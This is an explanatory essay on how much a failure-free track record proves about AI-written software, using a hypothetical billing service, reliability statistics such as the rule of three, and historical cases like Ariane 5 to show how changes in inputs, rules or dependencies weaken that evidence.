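# Can a good track record justify relying on AI-built systems when conditions change?

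## What does it mean to trust an AI-built system because it has worked so far?

AI models now write a good deal of the software that businesses run. Someone describes what a program should do, and a coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and changes code with tools, over many steps) produces it. An AI-built system is software written wholly or mostly by an AI model. People often put such systems to work without reading the code. They justify this by pointing out that the system has run for months without trouble, or that the agent that wrote it has done good work before. Engineers have long made the same argument about software written by people. But a track record comes from past conditions, and conditions change as businesses expand, get busier and attract thieves.

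Simon Willison describes this habit in his own work in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (May 2026). He no longer reads every line his coding agent writes, even for production software, meaning software in real use. Willison has 25 years of experience as a software engineer and co-created Django, a popular framework for building websites, so inexperience doesn't explain the habit. He had spent the previous year insisting on a distinction between "vibe coding" and "agentic engineering". In vibe coding, a person asks for a program and tries it, but never looks at the code. Willison thinks this is fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that handles other people's information. In agentic engineering, a professional uses the same agents but takes care of security, maintenance and performance. Reading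 the code had been much of the difference between the two, and Willison found that he had partly stopped doing it.

He gives two reasons. The first is his experience with routine work. If he asks Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, for a small web service that queries a database and returns the result, he expects it to get the job right, with tests and documentation. The second comes from his years as an engineering manager in larger organisations. When another team handed over a service for resizing images, he read the documentation, resized some images, and started building on it. He would read the code only if bugs or slowness appeared. He now treats the agent's work in much the same way.

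Joe Ruscio, who hosted the conversation behind the post, adds a point in the same direction in Heavybit's *Ep. #9, The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*. In a large company one engineer wrote a critical piece of code, perhaps a second approved it after a glance, and by now both may have left. If that is the usual standard, an unread change from an agent is less of a departure than it sounds. (This is a remark from experience, and neither man offers a count.)

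Willison worries about accountability, because a team that ships bad software damages its professional reputation, while Claude Code has no reputation to damage. He also warns of a "normalization of deviance", in which each unread change that turns out well makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. In the podcast, he asks how long he should wait before trusting version 4.7 of Claude, having built up trust in version 4.6. He makes an exception for anything "security adjacent", which he still reviews, and says that recognising what counts takes years of practice.

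Willison (2025) suspected that knowing when to skip a close reading was becoming a key skill, and called the thought "deeply uncomfortable". By August 2026, Willison (2026) was emphasizing the need to verify changes with confidence, and wrote that reading every line was one way to do that but had never been the most effective. It would be unfair to read him as saying that a good record makes checking unnecessary.

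The comparison with another team is right that nobody reads all the code they depend on. But the manager who accepts the image service has more to go on than a few resized images. The other team has a reputation to lose, which gives him a reason to expect care even in the parts he hasn't tried. Anthropic has a reputation too, but it rests on the agent's work for all its customers, and one firm's faulty service would barely affect it. The manager can also ask the other team about its code. In *409 posts tagged “ai-assisted-programming”*, Willison quotes a sketch by Florian Herrengt of a team trying to fix the same bug for the fourth time. The person who worked on the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and offers to ask Claude. The sketch isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows where the comparison can fail. Willison's fallback is to look at the code when something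 goes wrong, and that helps only if somebody can understand it.

### Two kinds of record

Without the reputation and the colleagues, trust has to depend mostly on the track record. Willison appeals to two different records, which are easy to confuse.

When he writes that Claude Code has been "proving itself", he is referring to the builder's record, meaning how often earlier work by the AI that writes the systems turned out sound. In the podcast, he says he has expected working code roughly nine times out of ten since November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI released markedly better models for coding.

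Elsewhere in the same post, however, he says he has come to value use above tests and documentation. An agent can now produce a project with a hundred commits (saved changes), an attractive introduction and thorough tests in half an hour, and he cannot tell by looking whether somebody laboured over it. He values a vibe-coded tool that its owner has used every day for two weeks more than one an agent has just produced. He sets a higher standard for companies, which he thinks should not adopt a customer database unless two other giant enterprises have used it successfully for six months. This evidence is the system's record, meaning what one running system has handled and how often it is known to have failed.

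Willison reports in *64 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”* that Jarred Sumner used coding agents to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a different programming language, adding more than a million lines. Claude Code has run on the new version since a release of 17 June 2026, and about three weeks later Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". This record is decent evidence that the new Bun does the job Claude Code gives it, but weaker evidence about Bun in other people's programs, which may use different parts of it. There is also reason for caution about Sumner's report, because he works at Anthropic and failures can occur without users noticing them. Sumner did not rely on the record alone, since Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions that check its behaviour, and the suite did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

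A system's record is evidence that the same code will keep doing the same sort of work, while a builder's record is evidence that the agent's next piece of work will probably be sound if the task resembles the earlier ones. Willison's nine in ten, even if exact, would apply to pieces of work, so it would not mean that a service written by the agent handles nine requests in ten correctly. The service might handle every request correctly, or it might fail whenever a customer has two addresses. A piece of work that ran properly when Willison tried it may also contain a fault that neither he nor the agent has run into.

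Different events also weaken the system's record and its builder's record. When Anthropic replaces Claude 4.6 with 4.7, the builder's record becomes doubtful because a different model will write the next change, but a system already running does not change. When a system starts receiving unfamiliar requests, its own record becomes weaker evidence, while the builder's record stays as good as before. If an agent rewrites a tenth of a system that has run well for a year, that year is still some evidence about the untouched code, although new code can break old code. For the rewritten tenth, the only evidence is the builder's record and whatever tests anyone runs.

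### Relying, and having good reason to

Relying on a system means acting as though it will work, for instance by sending its output to customers unread. Whether someone has good reason to do so depends on the evidence about how likely the system is to fail and on how much harm a failure would do. People can easily rely on a system without having good reason to. Ruscio told Willison that he had spent two or three weeks adding features to a side project before he noticed that he had never looked at the code. The project still worked, but he had not considered whether he needed to read the code. Relying on it may have been harmless, since it was a side project, but the fact that nothing went wrong does not show that he had good reason to.

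The same evidence can be enough for one use and too little for another, depending on how much harm a failure would do. Two weeks of trouble-free use might well justify relying on a tool that sorts the user's own photographs, but it would be weak support for relying on a program that charges other people money.

The best-known recent figure on how often people use AI-written code without checking it comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people, the vast majority of them software engineers. All had used AI in their work within the past year, and 58% said their team or company used it on business-critical or mission-critical services. 48% completely agreed that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it, 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed. Only 4% completely agreed that they trust such code to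 be functionally correct.

Many developers, then, rely on code they do not fully trust. But the survey does not show that half of them never check it, as the publicity suggested. Sonar (2026) announced the result as "Yet Only 48% Verify It", and ITPro reported in the headline of *So much for ‘trust but verify’* that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. Someone who "somewhat agrees" that they always check presumably checks most of the time. The question also leaves "check" undefined, so a respondent who ran the program once and one who read every line could give the same answer. In a 2025 Cloudsmith survey that ITPro mentions, 67% said they actively review code before deployment, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording.

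Sonar sells code-review software and describes itself as the "trust and verification layer for AI code". It also uses the survey to claim that users of its product are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code. None of this makes the 48% figure false, but Sonar benefits if people think AI code is checked too little.

The fieldwork also predates the models that changed Willison's habits, so the figures may already understate how much code goes unread. Willison reports in *agentic-engineering* that Anthropic says its merged code changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day in September. He also quotes three people writing about how the Claude Code team reviews code, who call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The software company StrongDM even has a rule against human review.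 Anthropic's figures describe one unusual company, which sells the agent in question, so they cannot represent the industry.

### A billing service

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write its billing service, which takes each customer's orders, applies prices, discounts and tax, and sends an invoice. The service has issued 60,000 invoices in six months with no known errors. Billing is a useful example because SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* lists the movement of money among the areas where code that merely looks correct is dangerous. SRLabs is a consultancy that sells security audits, so it too has something to gain from the warning, but the warning is hard to dispute in the case of invoices.

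The company has what engineers might call a clean record, a period of use with no *known* failure. The service may still have failed without the company finding out. Customers will probably complain if it charges them twice, but they may well keep quiet if it fails to charge them for delivery.

Perhaps most of those 60,000 invoices were for ordinary monthly subscriptions, some carried a discount, and a few each month involved a refund. This mix of inputs and conditions, with the frequency of each, is the service's *operational profile*. A clean record shows how the service performed under that profile. It provides a lot of evidence about subscriptions, because the service has handled so many, and much less about refunds.

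Now suppose the agent wrote the code on the assumption that every currency has two decimal places. The Japanese yen has none in everyday use, so the service would get invoices in yen wrong, but nobody would see the mistake until a customer paid in yen. This is a *latent defect*, a fault already in the system that has not yet met the conditions that trigger it. Real software in long use has such faults. In 2026, Willison and his colleague Alex Garcia used several AI models to help audit Datasette, his open-source tool for exploring data. They found what he calls "very subtle bugs" that led to security fixes in both the stable and experimental versions. The audit shows that software can seem sound while it contains faults that its own maintainer has not found. It is not evidence against AI-written code in particular, because Willison does not say in his announcement how old the bugs were or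 whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

A *distribution shift* is a change in the operational profile, or in what counts as a right answer, since the period the track record covers. Customers who pay in yen would change the operational profile. A new tax rate would change the right answer, so if the service produced the same invoice for the same order as last month, the invoice would now be wrong.

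The company could check the service instead of relying on its track record. In a *spot check*, someone examines a sample and accepts the rest. A clerk might recalculate 50 of the month's 10,000 invoices, or an engineer might read one in twenty of the agent's code changes. *Full verification* means checking every output, or all the code, against a stated requirement. The company might have a second program recalculate each invoice before it goes out, or engineers might try to prove mathematically that the code always applies the tax rules correctly. Either way, someone first has to write a *specification*, a statement of what the system must do, which here means defining a correct invoice. A company that adopted its billing service because it seemed to work may never have had one.

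The company faces three changes. It will start selling in a new market with its own currency, tax rules and customer habits. Its volume will grow from 10,000 invoices a month to 1,000,000. Finally, a fraudster will open an account. Ordinary customers order what they need, but the fraudster will try one odd order after another until the service makes a mistake in his favour, and then repeat that order as often as he can.

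## How much does a record without failures prove if nothing changes?

Suppose none of the three changes has reached the billing service yet. The same customers order the same things in the same proportions, and nobody touches the code. This is the case where a track record is easiest to rely on. The 60,000 invoices without a known error are evidence that the service will keep working, but weaker evidence than most people would guess.

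### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the service gets any one invoice wrong. If each invoice is an independent trial with the same p, the chance of n correct invoices in a row is (1 − p)^n. A clean record cannot reveal p, because even a poor service may have a lucky run, but it makes large values of p hard to believe. The *95% upper bound* is the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of the record observed. It is the value of p that solves:

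(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They advise using it for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out only a risk above roughly 3%, and a smaller risk may still worry a patient.

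For the billing service, the 95% bound is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. At 10,000 invoices a month, a service with that error rate would average three wrong invoices in six months and have a 5% chance of producing none. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*), and the bound weakens to about 1 in 13,000. A single known error would have a similar effect, moving the 95% bound to about 1 in 12,600.

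The calculation assumes a failure rate and works out how likely the record would be. It therefore does not show that there is a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below 1 in 20,000. That probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the service issued any invoices. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that these two kinds of "confidence" have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

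### Errors that nobody reports

The rule of three assumes that every failure is counted, but the company counts only the wrong invoices that customers report. Suppose they report one in ten. The chance that an invoice is both wrong and reported is then p/10, and the clean record puts an upper bound of 3/60,000 on that chance. The bound on p itself is ten times higher, at 30/60,000, or 1 in 2,000. The company could be sending out five wrong invoices a month and still have a 5% chance of hearing about none of them in half a year.

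In general, if customers report a fraction r of the errors, the bound is 3/(rn). But nobody at the company knows r, and it probably varies by type of error. Suppose customers report nine in ten overcharges but only one in a hundred undercharges. The same 60,000 invoices would then put an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of overcharging, but only 1 in 200 on the rate of undercharging, which is 50 invoices a month. The company might be steadily losing money even though no errors had been reported.

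Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect failure detection a condition of using the method, and they add that one failure can mask another. The level of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious. Their results come from worked scenarios, not accidents on the road. A billing log has the same gap if it records "invoice corrected" but not in whose favour.

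### The chance of another clean six months

The company may care less about p than about whether the next six months will go as well as the last. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London concluded that if the only evidence is t hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is about even.

The result takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt). Suppose also that, before seeing the record, every value of λ looks equally plausible. The record then gives each value a weight proportional to e^(−λt), because high rates would probably have produced a failure by now. The chance of a further s clean hours at a given rate is e^(−λs). Averaging this over all the rates, with those weights, gives:

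chance of s more clean hours = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half. After six months without a failure, the billing service has an even chance of running six more without one, and a 20% chance of running two more years. The company can be 95% sure only of the next nine or ten days. To be 95% sure of the next six months, it would need a clean record of nine and a half years.

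Even with "no other evidence", the 50% figure depends on the assumption that all failure rates are equally plausible. That assumption is fairly pessimistic, since it gives a failure every minute as much weight beforehand as a failure every century. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different ways of expressing ignorance lead to conflicting conclusions when nobody has yet seen a failure. Another standard choice, which weights each rate λ by 1/√λ, raises the chance of a second clean period from 50% to 71%. A third, 1/λ, leads to the absurd conclusion that a system with no failures so far will never fail. The 50% figure is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how little the record can show alone.

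The evidence needed also grows quickly as the requirement becomes stricter. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that 95% confidence in a failure rate below one per 100 million hours requires 300 million hours of failure-free operation, or about 34,000 years on a single machine.

### Miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind is about driverless cars, which rely on trained models rather than AI-written code, though the arithmetic is the same. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about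 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require the fleet to keep driving until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

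Ten years later, one company has driven almost that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. But according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died when another car hit him. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the human figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of blame, so this one has to count too. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Clubic says that Waymo still lacks the mileage to analyse fatal crashes separately.

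The same miles support a much stronger claim about injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, found 81% fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles. The human benchmark is somewhat disputable, because people often don't report minor crashes and Waymo has to correct for that. A record provides good evidence about common failures much sooner than about rare ones. If the billing company mainly fears sending an invoice for a thousand times the right amount, and could tolerate one such error in a million invoices, it would need three million invoices without one. That would take 25 years at its present volume.

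### Evidence from before the launch

The RAND calculation treats the cars as if nobody knew anything about them before they went on the road. In practice there is usually some earlier evidence, from tests or from similar systems, and Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor states how plausible each failure rate was beforehand (the prior), then uses the record to update those probabilities. Zhao and colleagues object that few assessors can honestly state a complete prior. With few or no failures in the record, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have chosen only because they made the mathematics easy.

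Their remedy is *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what he can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the company tested the billing service on several years of old orders before launch, and that half of the earlier services that passed a similar test turned out to get no more than one invoice in a million wrong. The company can then defend 50% confidence that this service is equally good. It wants to know how confident it can be, after 60,000 correct invoices, that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 20,000.

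In the worst prior, the good services are as bad as the statement allows, with a failure rate of exactly one in a million invoices. The other half are barely unacceptable, with a failure rate just above 1 in 20,000. These are more dangerous than much worse services, which would nearly always have produced an error by now, because they are more likely to get through six months without one.

Imagine 100 such services, 50 of each kind. A good one gets through 60,000 invoices cleanly with a probability of 94%, so about 47 of the 50 do. A bad one has a 5% chance, so two or three do. Of the 49 or 50 services with clean records, about 47 are good, which is 95%. The general formula, where θ is the confidence before launch, ε the failure rate of a good service and p the highest acceptable rate, is:

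confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The result depends a good deal on what the company could defend at the start, and on whether it hears about errors:

| Confidence before launch | After 60,000 clean invoices, if customers report every error | If they report one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 13% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

If customers report every error, a record without failures can raise a company's confidence in its system from 50% to near certainty, but if they report only one in ten, confidence stays close to its level before launch.

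*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than assuming the worst, because cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. Being candid means putting everything one knows into the prior and using the whole range of results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. If the billing service prices an order, discounts it, then adds tax, and each step has a clean record of 60,000, adding the three bounds gives 1 in 6,700, while the record of finished invoices directly gives 1 in 20,000.

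This is a fair criticism when the company wants a best estimate, such as how much money to set aside for corrections. It is weaker when the company is deciding whether to let the service run unwatched, because an overly optimistic prior could then do real damage. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that an assumption that is conservative for one question may be too optimistic for another, so the assessor has to work out the worst case for each question.

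### Can software fail at random?

All of these methods assume that errors occur at random. Some engineers think this assumption is wrong for software. Code does not wear out the way a pump does, so if the billing service gets a certain order wrong today, it would have got the same order wrong on its first day. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that methods borrowed from hardware therefore produce overly optimistic failure rates. They also point out that industry is divided. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, allows statistical evidence about software, while DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, does not let engineers treat software failure rates like those of hardware.

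Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically. In their model, a program is always right or always wrong on a given input, and chance only affects which input comes next. The failure rate is the combined frequency of the inputs the program gets wrong. If the billing service always fails for customers with two addresses, and one order in 30,000 comes from such a customer, its failure rate is 1 in 30,000, even though nothing about the code is random. I think this fully answers the objection that code does not wear out.

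But Daniels and Tudor have better objections. They imagine a program that keeps a running count in a memory cell whose highest value is 65,535. The program works perfectly that many times, then the count returns to zero and the next run fails. A billing service with this fault that handled 60,000 invoices in its first six months would break about halfway through the seventh, even if the customers, the orders and the code stayed the same. Their second example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If someone started it on 1 March 2016, it would run without fault for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

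Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the conditions of the model. A Bernoulli process is a series of trials, like coin tosses, in which the chance of success is fixed and doesn't depend on earlier results. If a program carries a count from one run to the next, the runs are not independent. If it reads the date, the date is an input, and the record contains no runs with tomorrow's date. Someone who applied the method properly would therefore not have been confident about 29 February.

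Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but the owner of an AI-built system can't use its record to rule out a hidden count. Someone has to look inside the program to do that, and people hope a good record will spare them the work. Even the people who made a system may not know what it depends on. Ladkin recounts a test in the North Sea in which a ship's radar stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals. The manufacturer said the radar didn't use GPS, and only the suppliers of its parts could explain that one small component took its timing from the satellites.

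In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2015) complains that anyone can propose a model and add that it works only if the data have the right properties. Jones argues that engineers should first find out what properties their data have. People have done that work in at least one field. British regulators require statistical evaluation of the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, and *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes the method as a success there. Ladkin's simplified version of such a device has one input and one output, and it clears its memory after each shutdown command. Engineers have also spent decades studying the conditions the device works in. Few business systems are this simple and run in conditions this well studied.

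Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT who works on system safety, is one of the harshest critics of treating software as "proven in use". Leveson (2013), in *RE: Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, argued that running a package millions of times does not mean every statement in it has run that often. Code for handling errors may never run at all, even in testing. She gave the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4. The part that mattered had run only a very few times on Ariane 4. She also said that she knew of many counter-examples to the statistical method, but no empirical studies showing that it works in practice.

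In the message that Leveson was answering, Ladkin (2013) called the method mathematically well established but had already conceded that its assumptions mostly make it "impractical for use with real SW and real systems". He considered Ariane a case of breaking the rules, because the new rocket supplied inputs that the old one never had. Despite the tone of their exchange, both think that most records fall short of what the method needs. They disagree about whether that discredits the method or the people who misuse it. I find Ladkin more persuasive on that question, but Leveson's warning is more useful for a company that has a clean record and has never read its code.

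### How well the billing record fits

The billing service meets some of the conditions. A trial is easy to define, because an order goes in and an invoice comes out. The service has some memory, such as a customer's unpaid balance, but Ladkin and Littlewood allow for this if the assessor can treat the stored history as part of the input. That would work for the balance but not for a running count of invoices, so someone would have to check whether the service keeps one.

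The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Perhaps the 60,000 invoices went to 10,000 subscribers who each ordered the same thing six times. If the service billed a subscriber correctly in January, it would almost certainly do so again in February, so the company learned very little from the later invoices. For a new customer drawn from the same mix, the record is then closer to 10,000 trials than 60,000, and the bound is nearer to 1 in 3,300. But for existing subscribers, the record is better evidence than the rule of three implies, as long as they keep ordering the same things.

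Like any billing program, the service also reads the date. Six months of operation cannot include every month-end and holiday, and may well miss the end of a tax year. The record does not show how the service behaves on the missing dates, though the company can test them.

The service may also have changed during the six months. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. If the coding agent altered the service after four months, the present version may have handled only 20,000 invoices, and the bound is about 1 in 6,700. The company also cannot find ten errors, have the agent fix them, and treat the result as a clean record, because ten errors suggest that there are others still to find.

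Perfect failure detection is the condition the company is furthest from meeting. It knows about the errors that customers reported. Unless it has another way to find errors, 1 in 20,000 is the best case, and 1 in 2,000 is a more sensible figure to plan with.

Both figures are also averages over the present mix of invoices. If five invoices a month involved a refund, the service has handled 30 refunds, and by the rule of three its error rate on refunds could still be as high as one in ten. Even that rate would hardly affect the overall failure rate while refunds are this rare.

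## What is the record worth when the business changes?

But refunds may not stay rare. If the company starts selling shoes, which people often order in two sizes and then return one pair, refunds could go from five a month to a thousand. The code and its chance of getting a given refund wrong would stay the same, but the bound of 1 in 20,000 would no longer apply.

### Four kinds of change

The mildest change is a new mix of familiar cases. The service has issued some refunds and some invoices in foreign currency, and now it has to issue many more. A case that the service has never handled, such as the first invoice in yen, is more serious because the record contains no direct evidence about it. A government can also change the right answer by raising a tax rate. Systems that the service depends on can change too, such as the bank feed that supplies its exchange rates.

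Opening in a new market can easily bring all four at once, but the company at least knows it has made that move. Some shifts happen without anyone deciding on them. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with human-written software that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the machine became more dangerous as they gained experience.

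### Reweighting the record

When the mix changes but the cases are familiar, the old record is still useful, provided the company counts it differently. It has to divide the invoices into types. Let pᵢ be the chance that the service gets an invoice of type i wrong, and let w′ᵢ be that type's share of the new mix. Then:

new failure rate = w′₁p₁ + w′₂p₂ + … = Σ w′ᵢpᵢ

Say that 2% of the 60,000 invoices were in foreign currency, and that the expansion will raise this to 60%. The rule of three gives each type its own bound:

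| | Home currency | Foreign currency |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices in the clean record | 58,800 | 1,200 |
| 95% upper bound on the error rate | 0.005% (1 in 19,600) | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| Share of the new mix | 40% | 60% |
| Contribution to the new bound | 0.002% | 0.15% |

The new bound is about 0.15%, or 1 in 660, roughly 30 times the old figure. Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

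The 30 is the factor by which the share of foreign invoices has grown. A clean record is consistent with about three expected errors, and in the worst case all three belong to the type whose share is about to grow the most. So if the error rate within each type stays the same, the bound rises by the largest factor by which any type's share has grown. The 0.15% holds with 95% confidence when worked out this way, for the record as a whole. A type that stays small can raise the bound nearly as much as one that comes to make up most of the business. If refunds rose from 0.05% of invoices to 1%, the bound would be 20 times higher, although almost all of the company's work would look the same as before.

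The service won't necessarily make 30 times as many errors, and it may handle euros perfectly, but the company would be moving most of its business onto the part of the service it knows least about. At 10,000 invoices a month, it could be sending out 15 wrong ones each month, where the old bound allowed one every two months. If customers report only one error in ten, it could be 150. The company would need another 34,800 clean foreign invoices, or nearly six months' worth, to bring the bound back to where it was.

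The company can do this calculation only if its log shows each invoice's type. If nobody recorded the currency, the company has only the average. Salako and Muhammad warn about this kind of missing detail.

The error rate within each type also has to stay the same, and "foreign currency" may be too broad a type for that. Perhaps the old foreign invoices were mostly in euros and the new ones will be in Polish zloty. Narrower types would make the assumption safer, but each would contain fewer invoices, so the bound on its error rate would be weaker.

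Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found the same problem with a trained model that detects objects in road images. Across a set of test images, the model found 65% of nearly 25,000 people, and almost the same share on clear days. On rainy nights it found 58%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 people out of 22, from which the researchers estimate a rate of 25% after allowing for the small sample. Anyone who relied on the overall figure in a foggy town would greatly overestimate how many people the model would detect.

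Twenty-two people is a small sample, and this was the worst of the conditions reported in detail, but a standard 95% interval for 5 out of 22 still reaches only 45%. The experiment shows how little an average may reveal about a condition that hardly contributes to it. It tested images sorted by weather and light, however, so it does not show a model failing on the road after a move. The researchers' remedy would also be easy to misuse. When they deliberately filed some of the clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog improved, and a small amount of misfiling was enough because there were so few real foggy cases.

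### Cases the service has never met

If the record contains no invoices of a certain type, the rule of three can't limit the error rate for that type, because it would have to divide by zero. The rate could be anything up to 100%. With the two-decimal defect described earlier, it would be 100% for yen. If 60% of the new invoices were in yen, the service would get 60% of its invoices wrong, even if it had processed 60,000 correctly in the past.

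Even rare unfamiliar cases can cause trouble. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Engineers switch this mode on with a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's record of ordinary use leaves the mode out because nobody thinks it relevant. If a customer then installs the software in equipment that occasionally produces the same combination by accident, the software will fail each time, even though every other input is as common as before. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore say that the old and new distributions of inputs must be identical, "not merely similar".

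The best-known real case is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to human-written software in the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is pointing and moving. The system's design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

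One routine in this software aligned the instruments before launch. It did nothing useful after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

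The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large, and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

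The engineers identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the variable that overflowed, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. In 1992 the project also dropped a plan to include the real units in full-flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. The Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that earlier use had validated such equipment.

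A longer record on Ariane 4 would not have helped. Schäbe and Braband count 116 Ariane 4 missions up to 2003, many of them after the accident. If the software worked on all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 39 on its failure rate per flight. That bound applies only to Ariane 4's trajectory, and no earlier flight had followed Ariane 5's. Leveson remarks that the part that mattered had run only a few times. This fits the restart feature, but the routine containing the faulty conversion also ran during Ariane 4's ascent, where the numbers stayed small.

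The European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the repairs, which included switching the routine off after lift-off and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics. The agency also had all the software embedded in the rocket's equipment re-examined, with no more exemptions for a good record on the previous rocket.

### When the right answer changes

If the agent hard-coded a 20% tax rate and the government raises the rate to 21%, the service will get every affected invoice wrong. In the formula, the shares stay the same, but the error rate for taxed orders jumps from almost zero to 100%. Strong evidence from the record that the service always charges 20% is now strong evidence that it charges the wrong amount.

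If the service reads the rate from a table that an employee keeps up to date, the record is still good evidence that the service multiplies and rounds correctly. But the change may require the service to use two rates for the same product, which it has never had to do. For example, a customer who returns something bought before the increase should usually get back the tax at the old rate.

### When a dependency changes

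Something the company's service depends on may change without the company's consent or even its knowledge. For example, the bank could start quoting the yen per 100 units instead of per unit. The billing code, which hasn't changed, would still treat the number as the rate for one yen.

*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) works through an invented example. A company makes temperature sensors whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The maker of a supporting chip discontinues it, so the company switches to a replacement that, according to extensive documentation, executes the old instructions exactly as before. A new customer then installs the sensor in a plant that gets extremely hot for a few hours every day. The sensor is designed for such heat, but the earlier plants got that hot only when something went wrong, and then they shut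 down.

The new chip is more sensitive to these conditions and reports errors more often, sometimes four at once. The software has too little memory to log so many errors three times in a row, so it crashes. In the earlier plants, each shutdown restarted the software before its memory filled. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although its safety requirement allows one failure in about ten years.

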